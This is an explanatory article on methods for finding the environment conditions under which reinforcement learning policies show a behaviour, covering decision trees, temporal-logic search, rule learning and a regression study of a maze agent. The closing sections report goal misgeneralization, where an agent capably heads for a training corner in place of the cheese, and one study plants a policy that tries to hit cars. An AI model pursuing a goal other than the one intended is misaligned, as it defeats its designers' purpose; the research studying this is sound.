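# Identifying the environment conditions under which a reinforcement learning policy shows a given behaviour

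## What it means to explain when a policy does something

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in what the agent observes and returns an action. Engineers mostly judge a policy by its average score, which doesn't show when the policy fails. If a fifth of a policy's episodes happen in the dark, an 80% success rate could mean that it fails one time in five everywhere, or that it always fails in the dark and never in daylight. Telling such cases apart requires finding conditions, which are statements about the environment, such as "the light is dim and the floor is wet", under which the policy is more or less likely to show a particular behaviour.

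Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. In one example, from *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020), an adversary chases an agent on an eight-by-eight grid with a goal square and three fuel pods. The state is the position of everything on the grid, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The next state is uncertain in this game because the adversary moves partly at random. The reward is positive for each pod and for the goal, and negative for capture. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. The agent is trained to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time, with later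 rewards counting for less. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image, and not the full state.

A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode. The rollout can take place in the real environment, in a simulator, or in a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A rollout in a world model is called an imagined rollout. The policy picks an action, the program draws the next state from the model's prediction, and this repeats until the episode ends, without using the real environment.

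Explaining when a policy does something means comparing two probabilities. One is the base rate, P(behaviour), taken over all the environments being considered. The other is P(behaviour | condition), the rate among only those environments where the condition holds. If a condition holds in every environment, the two are equal and the condition explains nothing. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a barn fire. Oxygen was necessary for the fire, but the buildings that did not burn had oxygen too, and someone asking why the barn burned wants to know what was different about it. Ordinary policy evaluation instead computes the expected return from following a policy and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, usually holds the environment fixed. Here the policy stays fixed and the environment varies.

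### Two definitions of behaviour

To count how often a behaviour occurs, one must first decide what counts as an instance. Acharya and colleagues define a behaviour as a strategy together with an outcome, and they identify both from trajectories. The outcome is success or failure. For the strategy, an expert lists milestones, such as reaching a pod or the goal, and a program labels each time step by the milestone that comes next. The steps before the agent picks up a pod might carry the label "agent at fuel closest to goal". Acharya and colleagues say that they use the word "strategy" loosely, since the agent may reach a milestone that it was not optimising for. One of the seven labels in their game is "agent caught", which describes the adversary's success more than a plan by the agent.

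Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function m from policies to real numbers, where a larger m(π) means that the policy π shows the behaviour more strongly. Their examples all average some feature of the policy's output over a fixed set of observations. To measure tailgating, one collects observations in which the car is close behind another and averages 1 − π(SLOWER | o), the probability that the policy does anything except slow down. If a policy gave SLOWER probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 in three such observations, its tailgating score would be (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5.

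The calculation needs no rollouts, so it takes little compute and avoids the noise they introduce. It also has a derivative with respect to the network's weights, which would let researchers investigate which training data made the behaviour more common. And it can capture a pattern that no single decision reveals. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of all queries, which is odd even though each choice looks harmless on its own.

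A measure of this kind leaves out the consequences of actions. For a highway simulator, the same paper describes six hand-picked observations in which turning left, turning right or speeding up led to a crash within two time steps, and defines a collision measure as the average probability of those actions. Computing the measure requires no crash, although crashes were used to choose the observations, and a policy that collides in another situation could still score low. The paper also notes that a measure based on changing lanes 20 metres behind another car will understate overtaking by a policy that prefers to wait until 10 metres, and that a policy may give arbitrary outputs for observations it never meets in practice. Taken literally, the definition's "any function from policies to numbers" would include a policy's failure rate in a given environment. Only the paper's explanation of the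 definition, which confines m to action probabilities, excludes consequences.

The trajectory definition is therefore more direct for finding conditions, because it labels every episode or time step and one can count the labels wherever a condition holds. A behaviour measure can also help find conditions if one compares its values under different observations. The difference π(a | o₁) − π(a | o₂) measures how much more likely the agent is to choose action a under o₁ than under o₂, but not whether that choice ends badly.

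Both definitions draw partly on the idea that behaviour is a disposition, the second explicitly. Rachum and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in 1949 that calling someone a smoker means saying what they are likely to do in certain conditions. A smoker is still a smoker while asleep. From this they derive four requirements: a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and has a limited scope outside which the agent's actions are irrelevant to it. Ryle thought of a dispositional statement as a ticket for inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, such a statement entitles people to predict and explain what a thing does without having found any hidden mechanism, just as they can know that a wire conducts electricity without having looked inside it.

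Later philosophers tried to say exactly when something is "disposed to M when C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal that an object has the disposition if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. This is very close to P(behaviour | condition). The standing objection is that nobody knows how to weight the possible cases. An experimenter in reinforcement learning avoids this problem by choosing a distribution of starting states, but the same policy may show different rates under another distribution.

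The other result concerns masking. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Similarly, a driving policy can speed up whenever the gap to the car ahead closes but never collide, because an automatic emergency brake intervenes. Its tailgating score will be high even though a count of collisions shows nothing wrong.

### Scoring a condition

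An invented example shows how to tell a good condition from a poor one. A warehouse robot runs 1,000 episodes and fails in 200. The light is dim in 300 of the 1,000.

| | Fails | Succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Bright light | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| All episodes | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The policy fails in 200 of 1,000 episodes, a base rate of 20%. In dim light it fails in 180 of 300 episodes, a conditional rate of 60%, which is three times the base rate. In bright light it fails in 20 of 700, or about 3%. Dim light also covers 90% of the failures (180 of 200). Coverage matters because a narrow condition can easily have a high conditional rate. A condition that held in only ten episodes, all of them failures, would have a conditional rate of 100% but miss 95% of the failures.

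The condition can also be treated as a forecast that the policy will fail whenever the light is dim and succeed otherwise. This forecast is right in 180 + 680 = 860 episodes, an accuracy of 86%, but always forecasting success would be right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always forecasting the more common outcome by averaging the accuracies within each class. The dim-light rule gets 180 of 200 failures right (90%) and 680 of 800 successes (85%), so its balanced accuracy is 87.5%. Always forecasting success gets 0% and 100%, which averages to 50%. Plain accuracy is more misleading the rarer the behaviour is. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) points out that with 5% positive cases, a classifier that never predicts a positive has 95% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

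The choice of score can reverse a ranking. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two classifiers that check the output of language models for violations, using 1,000 samples of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other samples, while the second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second had higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%). The two scores can also differ widely in reinforcement learning. Acharya and colleagues used a decision tree to predict success or failure in their grid game. It reached 86.92% accuracy, about the same as the invented dim-light rule, but only 65.86% balanced accuracy.

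Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose the robot improves until only 50 episodes in 1,000 fail, while dim light still accompanies 90% of failures and 15% of successes. Balanced accuracy remains 87.5%, but the chance of failure in dim light drops from 60% to 24%. An operator deciding whether to send the robot out needs to know that chance. Balanced accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which suits few real decisions.

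### Prediction, causation and representation

"The robot fails in dim light" can mean that dim light predicts failure, that dim light causes failure, or that something inside the policy represents dim light and influences its actions. The table supports only the predictive claim. If pallets also blocked the aisle in 250 of the 1,000 episodes, mostly at night, they could be causing the failures instead of the dim light.

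| | Episodes | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, pallets | 225 | 180 | 80% |
| Bright, pallets | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Dim, no pallets | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Bright, no pallets | 675 | 0 | 0% |

The totals are the same as in the first table, and dim light predicts failure as well as it did before. But once the pallets are accounted for, the light makes no difference. Brightening the warehouse would prevent none of the 200 failures, whereas clearing the aisles would prevent them all. An analyst can find this out by splitting the data if the recordings include the pallets, but not from the light readings alone. The reliable remedy is to intervene by changing one factor, holding the others fixed and running the policy again. This distinction matters when reading Acharya and colleagues, who claim only a correlation: they define a condition as a conjunction of feature tests that "correlates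 with a given strategy label".

Knowing that an environment condition causes a behaviour does not tell us how the policy produces it internally. Dim light might cause failures by making the camera image noisy and so disrupting the network's outputs, even if the network has no internal signal for "dim". A network may also carry information about the lighting that never affects its actions. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, strictly defines one kind of internal dependence. An agent shows it when its choice of action varies systematically with its internal information while the observation stays the same. For example, a robot would show this dependence if it slowed down at an empty-looking corner because it saw a pallet there ten seconds ago. Establishing this requires comparing internal states under identical observations,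 which a table of environments and outcomes does not do.

Philosophers drew a similar distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of David Lewis's analysis, an object is disposed to do M when C if it has some intrinsic property that, together with C, would cause it to do M. This requires more than a proportion of cases in which the object does M when C, and more than Ryle thought a useful prediction required. Ryle's position seems right for an operator who only wants to know when to keep the robot indoors, but an engineer who wants to repair the robot needs to know the cause, and may also need to know the internal property.

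### Conditions as a research goal

In 2019, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a programme to search for such conditions, called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. Its manager, Jiangying Zhou, asked in DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), "Under what conditions do you let the machine do its job?" Zhou gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can report that it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in such weather, based on more than 1,000 experiences. The other can report 99%, based on fewer than 100. The counts matter as much as the percentages because a rate estimated from fewer trials is less certain. A failure rate of 60% over 300 independent episodes has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, while six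 failures in ten episodes are compatible with a rate anywhere from roughly 26% to 88%.

In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for systems that would remember the conditions they had met, summarise their own behaviour as strategies, work out what those strategies depended on, and state their competence in terms a person could understand (DARPA, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*). Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported a plan for three years of research and one of demonstrations. Four companies won contracts worth $20.9 million in total, and DARPA now lists the programme as complete. DARPA also funded the work of Acharya and colleagues.

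The call's example of the desired output was a rule for a self-driving car: "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." Such rules were meant to identify the dependencies that control behaviour. Those dependencies are causal, and a rule learned only from recordings may not capture them. If most of the dirt roads in the data were also narrow, the learned rule could be about dirt even though the car slows down because the road is narrow.

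## Learning rules from recorded trajectories

A rule like DARPA's "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly" summarises many decisions. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built an early system for producing such summaries, so that people working beside a robot could ask when it would take some action and get an answer in words. They tried the system on hand-written conditional controllers and on reinforcement learning policies stored as tables or deep networks.

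The method records each state as a row of yes-or-no values for a set of predicates, which are tests such as "the light is dim" or "a pallet is ahead". To answer "When do you slow down?", the program gathers the rows in which the robot slows down and compresses them into a short logical expression. Suppose the robot slows down exactly when the light is dim, whether or not a pallet is ahead. The rows "dim, pallet" and "dim, no pallet" differ only in the pallet, so the program merges them and returns "when the light is dim". If no single condition covers all the rows, the program joins several with "or".

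This compression gets slow as predicates accumulate, because the work grows exponentially with their number. It can also fail to produce an explanation. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the method on policies for four tasks and got no explanation for two of them, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill). They had divided each feature into "low" and "high", which leaves only 16 possible rows for CartPole's four features. Over 10,000 recorded steps, the policy took the same action at least once in every possible row, so the merged expression was true everywhere. Decision trees avoid this problem by counting how often an action occurs in each kind of state, instead of checking only whether it ever occurs.

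### Growing a decision tree

Acharya and colleagues raised another objection, that ready-made predicates don't scale to complex tasks. Their program builds its own tests by combining simple quantities. It uses grid positions to compute the distances between the agent, the adversary, the goal and the fuel pods, then makes yes-or-no comparisons between those distances, such as whether the agent is farther from the goal than the adversary is. The positions, distances and comparisons make 132 features in total. Comparisons help because a decision tree tests one feature against one threshold at a time. Without a feature for "farther than the adversary", a tree would need many splits to express the same condition.

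The expert's milestones are small programs that use the current and previous states to detect events, such as the agent having just reached a pod. If the next milestone is a pod, the label for a time step also depends on whether that pod is closest to the agent, closest to the goal, farthest from the adversary, or none of these. The program recomputes this at every step, so the label can change while the agent is on its way. A pod that is initially "closest to goal" will often be "closest to agent" by the time the agent gets there. Since the features include the same distances, some labels may be easy to predict simply because of how they were defined.

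Acharya and colleagues train two trees on these data. The outcome tree takes only the features of the first state and predicts whether the episode will succeed. The strategy tree takes the features at every time step and predicts the next milestone. They train the strategy tree only on successful episodes, which can't end in capture or run out of time, so five of the seven labels should remain.

To grow a tree, the program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group with label k. It equals the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, have different labels. In the example of the 1,000 warehouse episodes, 20% fail, so the impurity starts at 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. Splitting on the light gives two groups:

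- Dim light (300 episodes, 60% failures): 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48
- Bright light (700 episodes, about 3% failures): 1 − 0.029² − 0.971² ≈ 0.056

The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.056 ≈ 0.18, so the split lowers impurity by about 0.14. The program tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split with the largest decrease, and repeats the search inside each group. Acharya and colleagues limit the tree's depth and require each further split to lower impurity by a minimum amount. Each path from the top of the finished tree to a leaf is a condition, formed by joining the tests along it with "and".

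The outcome tree had an accuracy of 86.92% and a balanced accuracy of 65.86%. On data from the same real environment, the strategy tree had 78.36% and 43.62%. (Always predicting the most common of its five labels would give a balanced accuracy of 20%.) Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so the outcome tree's accuracies on the two outcomes add up to about 132%. Plain accuracy lies between them, so the higher is at least 87% and the lower is between 32% and 45%. The lower one is for the rarer outcome, presumably failure, so the tree missed more than half of those episodes. These figures also imply that the common outcome made up at least 81% of the test episodes, so always predicting it might have matched the tree's plain accuracy.

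Acharya and colleagues say the strategy tree failed to find conditions for the rarer labels because the labels were unbalanced, and they suggest collecting more data or rethinking the milestones. The stopping rule may also contribute. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of time steps, the impurity before any split is 1 − 0.01² − 0.99² ≈ 0.02, and even a perfect test can't lower it by more than that. A tree with a minimum decrease of 0.03 would never make the split. Such omissions matter a good deal to anyone looking for rare failures, since a tree can score well while containing no condition for them. Giving rare labels more weight is a standard remedy, though it usually brings more false alarms.

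The conditions it finds are easy to read. One applies when the agent is closer to the goal than to the pod nearest the goal. Acharya and colleagues write that "the agent's strategy should be to go directly to the goal", although the rule only describes what the agent did. The rule is interesting because they had raised the reward for reaching the goal once all three pods were collected, to encourage the agent to fetch the pods first. It could mean that the agent skips pods that are too far out of its way, or it could mostly describe the ends of episodes, when no pods are left. We can't tell which from the tree alone.

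### Where in an episode things go wrong

A tree that looks only at the first state can't locate the point at which an episode turns bad. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, grow a single tree that predicts three things for every state: the agent's action, the value (the expected return from that state onwards), and the change in the state over the next time step. They score a candidate split by how much it reduces the impurity of each. For numerical quantities the impurity is a variance. They divide each reduction by the impurity of the whole dataset, to put the three on one scale, and add them up:

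Q* = θ₁ · Q(action)/I(action) + θ₂ · Q(value)/I(value) + θ₃ · Q(change)/I(change)

The weights θ let an analyst favour one kind of prediction. Each leaf is a box in the state space, and the program also uses the order of the recordings to estimate the probability of moving from one box to each of the others.

Bewley and Lawry first tried this on a car on a straight road with walls at both ends, using policies they had computed exactly rather than trained. With equal weights and up to 200 leaves, the tree predicted actions and changes almost as well as trees built to predict only one of them, but it did worse on value. A leaf translates directly into a rule, for example that the car accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. Comparing leaves gives a counterfactual, in this case that the car would accelerate to the left if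 its speed were at least 0.045. This counterfactual describes the tree, but one can check it against the policy by giving the policy a state with the higher speed. Checking a similar claim about value would require running the policy from that state.

Bewley and Lawry's second test used a policy that lands a spacecraft in the game LunarLander and had the best score in a public collection of trained agents. They grew a tree from 100,000 recorded steps and used separate validation data to choose the version with 450 leaves. Although the game is symmetric, the tree showed higher value when the craft came in from the left. Approaches from the right were wider and occasionally missed the landing zone, after which the craft had to move along the ground into position. The craft also recovered smoothly from a tilt to the left but tended to overshoot when recovering from a tilt to the right. A good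 average score hides this kind of condition, and nobody could read it off a list of 450 rules. Bewley and Lawry found it by plotting averages over the leaves two features at a time and by joining leaves into simulated paths.

### Searching for sequences of events

Some conditions concern the order of events, for example a car that starts behind another and stays behind it until it has changed lanes. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search stored rollouts for such sequences and watch the matching clips. Users fill in drop-down menus for the start, the end and a constraint on what happens in between. The menus allow 30,000 different queries for a highway simulator. The program translates the query into linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". It then converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that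 reads the recording one frame at a time. The program reads forward until a matching sequence has just ended, then backward to find where it began. The search took 0.19 seconds on average, compared with 1.16 seconds to build the automaton.

People can use the query language without training in logic. In one test, 40 members of the public answered six questions with four options each, and the researchers excluded two people for finishing suspiciously fast. On four of the questions, about 90% of the rest answered correctly. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint.

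In a second study, Amitai and colleagues asked thirteen graduate students to find a planted condition. A normal driving policy controlled a car until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, when a second policy took over and tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, while five watched 40 clips chosen by an older method called HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when the choice of action matters most. Amitai and colleagues report better performance with ASQ-IT, and an earlier version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), also reports that ASQ-IT users were more engaged and more open to new hypotheses. With groups this small, one or two people could account for much of the difference in performance.

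One participant's reasoning shows a strength and a weakness of searching by hand. After watching two crashes, they proposed two triggers, "above another car" and "above another car in lane 2", and planned to compare clips of the car above another one in lane 2 with clips of the same situation in other lanes. This is the right comparison, because the two hypotheses predict different things only outside lane 2. In an earlier task, however, the same participant had searched for clips that end with the car in lane 1, hoping to see whether it would get there or crash. The experimenter had to explain that the program returns only matching clips, so the car reaches lane 1 in all of them. To estimate P(behaviour | condition), a user has to query for the condition alone and count how many of the matching clips show the behaviour. ASQ-IT shows up to four random matches at a time, and the viewer has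 to do the counting. Rachum and colleagues, one of whom also worked on ASQ-IT, point out that it doesn't measure behaviours and that its yes-or-no predicates can't express degree.

Query checking, a technique from software verification, automates the search for the condition. As Amitai and colleagues describe it, an engineer writes a statement with a gap, such as "it is always the case that ? implies failure at the next step", and a program looks for a formula to fill the gap. The formula would be a condition for failure that holds without exception. But query checking requires a formal model of the system, which is rarely available for a neural network acting in a simulator, and it is often harder than ordinary verification.

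### Rules with variables

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns rules that contain variables, so one rule can cover every distance up to a limit, whereas a drop-down menu or a fixed list of predicates can include only a limited number of distances and directions. Inductive logic programming is a search for logical rules that reproduce a set of examples. Each recorded time step is an example, which contains the facts that held at the time, the action the agent took, and the actions it didn't take. The rules should imply the action taken but not the others. A program called ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

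One test used a simulated warehouse, an 11-by-10 grid where two agents fetch requested shelves from among 32. Each agent sees only the seven-by-seven square around it. A typical learned rule is that an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Another is that it turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point is at least one cell to the east.

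Veronese and colleagues judge the rules by their activation rate. For each action, this is the percentage of the agent's uses of that action that the rules would also have produced. It corresponds to coverage in the previous section and has the same weakness, because a rule that applied in every state would have an activation rate of 100%, however often the agent did something else. Over ten training runs, the rate for the full set of rules rose from around 8% early in training but was still just under 30% at the end.

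The rate for picking up or putting down a shelf grew most during training, while the rates for movements hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues explain that movements can substitute for one another (three left turns make a right turn), so the same situation can lead to different actions. Another possible reason is that their predicates don't include the direction an agent is facing. If "north" doesn't mean "straight ahead", moving forward brings the agent closer to a shelf in the north only when the agent is facing north, and no rule could express this.

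They also tested which facts the rules relied on by randomly changing one kind of fact, for example from "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and recomputing the rate. The rules relied most on what the agent was carrying and where the requested shelves were, and least on the position of the other agent. The learned rules kept changing after the agents' average reward had levelled off, so rules learned from one saved version of a policy may be out of date for the next, even if both have the same average reward.

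### Running the rules in place of the policy

Rules can be tested by comparing their predictions with recorded actions. Terra and colleagues also test their rules by using them to control the environment. A user types a question such as "When will you uptilt?" about a policy that adjusts the angle of mobile-phone antennas. The system uses a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, only to translate the question into a database query, which retrieves the relevant time steps. The program then divides each feature into levels such as "low" and "medium", groups similar states by clustering, and keeps the most frequent states in each group. Any feature with the same level throughout a group's remaining states becomes part of a condition, and a fixed template turns the conditions into a sentence. Terra and colleagues also tried having three language models write the text from the data, but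 the models left out some of the information and made mistakes.

These explanations become a working policy when each condition is given a weight for each action and the policy chooses the action with the highest total. The best weight was P(action | condition), the share of time steps meeting the condition in which the original policy took the action. With this weight, the new policy matched 68% of the recorded actions, averaged over all tasks, compared with 60% when the weight was the coverage, P(condition | action).

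The rules did well in MountainCar. With five levels per feature and some tuning of the thresholds, they matched the recorded action in 93% of steps and got the car up the hill in at least some episodes, using on average 63% of the time allowed. In CartPole, rules with two levels per feature matched about 73% of actions but kept the pole up for only 17% as long as the best run. In LunarLander, they matched 41% of actions and the average reward was negative. Terra and colleagues explain that in these two tasks a few wrong actions in critical states can decide the episode. An explanation that is right for most steps can therefore still be wrong in those states.

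The antenna simulation, with seven base stations and 10,000 users, had a different result:

| Controller | Agreement with recorded actions | Total reward over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | – | 11.08 |
| Rules from Hayes and Shah's method | 72% | 10.54 |
| Clustering, two levels, fewer conflicting conditions | 70% | 10.88 |
| Clustering, six levels, tuned for agreement | 80% | 10.10 |
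| Clustering, six levels, untuned | 79% | 9.94 |

The rules that agreed least with the policy chose a different action in three steps out of ten, but they earned the most reward of any set, only 2% less than the policy itself. Running rules in the environment can show that they work well enough to replace the policy, which is useful to an operator who would prefer a controller that people can read. However, it is weak evidence that the rules describe what the original policy does.

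Both tests also somewhat favoured the rules. Terra and colleagues measured agreement on the same recordings they had extracted the rules from. They ran the rules in ten episodes with random seeds 0 to 9, but the recordings had also started from seed 0, so the rules faced starting positions that were already in the data.

### Missing features and unvisited states

In the warehouse example, a decision tree would pick out the pallets on its own if the recordings included them. Splitting on pallets gives one group of 250 episodes with an impurity of 0.32 and another of 750 with an impurity of 0, for a weighted average of 0.08. Splitting on the light gives 0.18, so the tree tests for pallets first, and a further split on the light doesn't lower the impurity. Without the pallets in the data, the same procedure returns "dim light", and the rule's high score doesn't reveal that anything is missing.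 Milestones can also leave things out. If an agent in Acharya and colleagues' game circled a pod for ten steps to dodge the adversary, each of those steps would carry the next milestone's label, and the method could not learn a rule about dodging.

Recorded trajectories cover the environment unevenly because the policy determines which states it visits. In Bewley and Lawry's road example, two of the four policies spent most of their time in narrow arcs of the space of positions and speeds. A robot that has learned to avoid wet floors will produce few episodes on them, and rules learned from those episodes are of little use for predicting what happens when it can't avoid one. Terra and colleagues handled such gaps by assigning any state that met none of the conditions to the nearest condition. In LunarLander, with two levels per feature, this applied to 17% of the recorded states on average.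 Some of these gaps arose because the program discards infrequent states before it writes the conditions. Keeping all the states lowered the average agreement, which they take as a sign that infrequent states are mostly outliers, but the infrequent states would also include rare failures.

Rules can also fail when the environment changes. Veronese and colleagues applied the rules learned in their small warehouse to recordings from a warehouse with 80 shelves. The activation rate fell for every action, though it stayed fairly high for picking up and putting down shelves.

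Even with good features and plenty of data, these methods find correlations. Planting a known cause, as Amitai and colleagues did, would test whether a rule learner can recover it. Their trigger would be hard to recover with a tree that uses only the current state. If the second policy stays in control after taking over, the car will go on hitting others in lanes 3 and 4, and the tree will link collisions to wherever the car is at the time. The tree would need a feature recording that the car had earlier been in lane 2 above another car, and someone would have to think of adding it.

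## A regression study of a maze-solving agent

Choosing features is easier when people can watch the agent and see what might matter. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze. The mazes varied, but in training the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agents still navigated the mazes well, but they often went to the corner instead of the cheese.

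Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It happens when a policy acts capably in an environment unlike its training environments but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. An agent that kept bumping into walls would instead be showing a loss of capability. In training, going to the cheese and going to the corner took much the same moves, so the reward did little to distinguish the two goals.

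There were 15 agents, each with a larger region for the cheese than the last, from the corner square alone up to the top-right 15 by 15 squares. Agents with larger regions were more likely to reach cheese anywhere in the maze, though its location still had some influence until the region was quite large. The agent with the five-by-five region is useful for studying conditions because it goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict which it would do in the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Grietzer and Turner (2023) then redid the statistics in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research). An overlapping team published the results as a paper, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues' *Understanding and Controlling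 a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

### The decision square

The agent, which the researchers call the mouse, starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. If the cheese lies on the path to the corner, you can't infer the mouse's preference from its route. Otherwise, the paths to the cheese and the corner are the same until they split at what the researchers call the decision square.

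They ran the policy once in each of 10,000 random mazes and discarded the mazes without a decision square. Mini and colleagues add that they also discarded mazes with the cheese in the five-by-five training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. This base rate is also the accuracy of always predicting "cheese". The policy picks its moves partly at random, so even a perfect description of the maze would not predict every outcome.

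Videos of the mouse suggested that it was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was close to the mouse and when it was close to the corner. Distance could be measured in steps walked or in a straight line, and "the corner" could mean the top-right square or the whole five-by-five region. Combining these choices gave ten distances. An eleventh feature measured how far the cheese was from the bottom-left of the image. Six of the eleven features, each used alone, had accuracies between 73.2% and 77.5%, above the 71.4% baseline.

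### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns several features into one probability. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant, the intercept:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The model then converts the total, z, to a probability, P(cheese) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. The program chooses the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable, with a small penalty that pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features towards zero. Unlike a decision tree, the model lets the probability change smoothly with distance, which is how Grietzer and Turner thought the mouse behaved after watching the videos.

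They fitted the model to 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest, repeating this with many random splits. Three features gave an accuracy of 82.4%:

| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

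Using the three distances cut the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. Neither write-up gives a balanced accuracy, but these figures put it between 69% and 88%. It would be 69% if the model got every cheese episode right and missed most of the others.

The coefficients mean little without units, and the researchers don't say whether they standardised the distances (rescaled each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). They must have rescaled them somehow, because the reported coefficients don't fit distances measured in squares. The cheese is always outside the five-by-five region, so it is at least five squares from the corner, and it is at least one step from the decision square. With distances in squares and the reported intercept of 1.355, z could be no higher than 1.355 − 5 × 1.405 − 0.577 − 0.516 ≈ −6.8. The model would then never give the mouse more than about a 0.1% chance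 of getting the cheese, but the mouse got it in 71.4% of the mazes. If the distances were standardised, a maze with average distances would have z = 1.355, or a 79% chance, which is plausible.

On that assumption, moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner divides the odds of the agent reaching the cheese by e^1.405, or about 4. The same increase in either of the other two distances divides the odds by about 1.7 or 1.8. The exact scaling is a guess, and Grietzer and Turner warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients. All three coefficients are negative regardless of the scaling, so greater distance goes with lower odds of reaching the cheese.

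### Features that overlap

The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. This overlap between features, called multicollinearity, makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The regression can show that the pair matters, but only mazes where one distance is long and the other short help distinguish their effects.

The usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. The overlap multiplies the variance of the feature's coefficient by this factor. For these two distances, R² is about 0.886² ≈ 0.785, so the factor is about 1/0.215 ≈ 4.65, which makes a coefficient's standard error about 2.2 times as large as it would be without the overlap. Grietzer and Turner report factors of 4.64 and 4.66 for the two distances, above their warning threshold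 of 4, and only 1.05 for the distance from the cheese to the corner.

Overlap between features can also change a coefficient's sign. When the walking distance between the cheese and the corner is considered alone, the mouse reaches the cheese less often as that distance increases. But the distance's coefficient became positive (+1.142) when Grietzer and Turner put all six predictive features into one model, which had an accuracy of 84.1%. In their first analysis, Turner and colleagues had similarly found that the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner, although that distance had a negative coefficient on its own. They wrote that they were confused by this, and a reader, Dan Braun, warned that with correlated features "even the sign may be misleading".

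Grietzer and Turner therefore kept only features that predicted well on their own and whose coefficients didn't change sign in the larger model. The three features in the table passed, and Grietzer and Turner treated the others as statistical artifacts. They describe the procedure, which a statistician suggested, as not fully rigorous.

One of the discarded features, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner, probably should have been kept. Let a be the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and b the number from the decision square to the corner. Since the maze has no loops, the walk from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square and is a + b steps long. If the model already contains a, a + b can only add information about b. Its positive coefficient in that model therefore means that the mouse is more likely to go for the cheese when the corner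 is more steps from the decision square, which is unsurprising. On its own, a + b has a negative coefficient because it includes a. Adding a + b to the three chosen features raised the accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, a larger gain than either of the distances to the cheese contributes.

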